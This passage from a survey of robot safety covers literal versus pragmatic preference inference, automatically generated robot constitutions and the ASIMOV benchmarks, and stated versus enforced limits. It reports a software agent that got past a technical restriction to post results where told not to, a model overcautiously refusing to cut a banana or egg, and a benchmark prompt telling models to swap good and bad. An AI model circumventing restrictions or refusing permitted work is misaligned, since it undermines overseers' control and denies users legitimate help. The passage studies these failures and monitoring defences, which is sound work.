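A robot that infers preferences also has to decide how much to read into what people do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a pragmatic listener wrongly assumes that a person is teaching it.

In one example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking uses the grass half the time, while someone who is teaching always uses it, to show that it's allowed. The person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, lowers its probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero, since a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was only walking, the pragmatic robot has become certain of something that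 may be false.

Milli and Dragan proved that the four possible pairings always rank in this order, from best to worst:

1. a teacher with a pragmatic robot
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a non-teacher with a literal robot
4. a non-teacher with a pragmatic robot

They conclude that the literal assumption is safer. The proof shows that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, but not that the literal robot is better on average. Suppose the pragmatic robot scores 10 with teachers and 4 with non-teachers, while the literal robot scores 6 and 5. If teachers and non-teachers are equally common, the pragmatic robot averages 7 and the literal robot 5.5.

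Data from people are stronger evidence. Milli and Dragan tested the literal and pragmatic robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations from *Showing versus Doing*, in which some of the 60 people were teaching and the rest were doing the task. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately from both groups, though its lead on the teachers' demonstrations could be due to chance. Only 70% of the teachers fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a non-teacher. But in a simulation of that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which would still have left it ahead. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

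This evidence comes from movement, and the evidence from language is more favorable to pragmatic robots. In the shape and mushroom games, pragmatic listeners did better overall than literal ones. Perhaps people adapt their words to a listener more reliably than they adapt their movements to an observer. Drawing conclusions from what someone doesn't mention still looks risky, though. A person who says "keep the coffee away from the laptop" may not have noticed the phone beside it, so a robot shouldn't conclude that the phone doesn't matter.

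### Rules in plain language

Orders and corrections usually concern one task, but people may also want rules that hold for every task, such as never pointing a knife at a person. A robot constitution is a list of such rules in ordinary language, which engineers place at the start of a model's prompt. Engineers wrote an early one by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

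The method started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw or a small child, and another edited it into the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. A language model merged the rules and amended them by repeatedly inventing a case where a rule failed and rewriting the rule to cover it.

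Their ASIMOV benchmark asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable, or violates a constitution if it has one, and compares its answers with people's. Some questions come from the pictures and others from hospital injury reports or science fiction. In a second version of the test, the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where guessing would get about 50%:

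| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

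Sermanet and colleagues report a top score of 84.3%, the average of the two figures in the last row. With a normal prompt, that row's constitution raised the model's score by only 4.1 points over having no rules, and a much shorter one did slightly better. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions. The long constitution helped far more when the prompt had corrupted the model's judgement. A specific rule like "do not exit the fenced area" still works then, because applying it doesn't require a sense of right and wrong. But at 300,000 characters, the constitution is as long as a short book, so few owners would read it, and it slows the robot down.

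Written rules can also be ambiguous. In a live test, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because of a rule protecting fragile objects. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. A person would use common sense to see that the rule about fragile objects shouldn't prevent cutting a banana, but rules are most necessary when a robot's common sense is poor.

Later versions of the benchmark test more of what a physical robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos of developing accidents and limits for a particular robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) report in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* that models trained to write out their safety reasoning satisfied such constraints better than earlier models. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics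 ER 2* claims further gains in following safety instructions and describes a humanoid that stops when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. These are the developers' own results.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule following don't adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. Even a model that answers them all correctly might not move safely. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out, for example, that resetting a simulator after each attempt doesn't show that a robot can recover from a mistake in the physical world.

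### Stated limits and enforced limits

A rule in a prompt is only text that the model takes into account. A policy that has learned from its training data to ignore instructions can ignore a constitution too. Even a model that follows instructions well may break a rule while pursuing its task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a software agent built for long tasks disobeyed an instruction about where to post its results, and got past a technical restriction to do so. It was following the task's public instructions, which said to post the results elsewhere. The failure was therefore partly a conflict between two sets of written instructions, and the agent followed the wrong one.

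OpenAI paused access to the model. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to do so helped. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but not all. OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity and says it has seen no serious circumvention since. The incidents show that stating a limit, even to a very capable model, isn't enough to enforce it, though one company's account of one model doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

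Sermanet and colleagues propose a similar design for robots, in which a separate "safety brain" checks each command before it reaches the motors. They haven't built the full system, but they tested the check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already taken control of the main model. With some constitutions, the checking model caught every dangerous command. It also caught them all without a constitution when given a carefully written prompt, so having a second check may matter more than the rules it applies.

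For a robot arm, engineers can enforce some limits in a controller below the policy. The controller can cap speed or force whatever the policy outputs, because it can measure both. It can't enforce "avoid harming living things" the same way, because that requires a model to classify what counts as harm, and the model might also classify cutting an egg as harmful.
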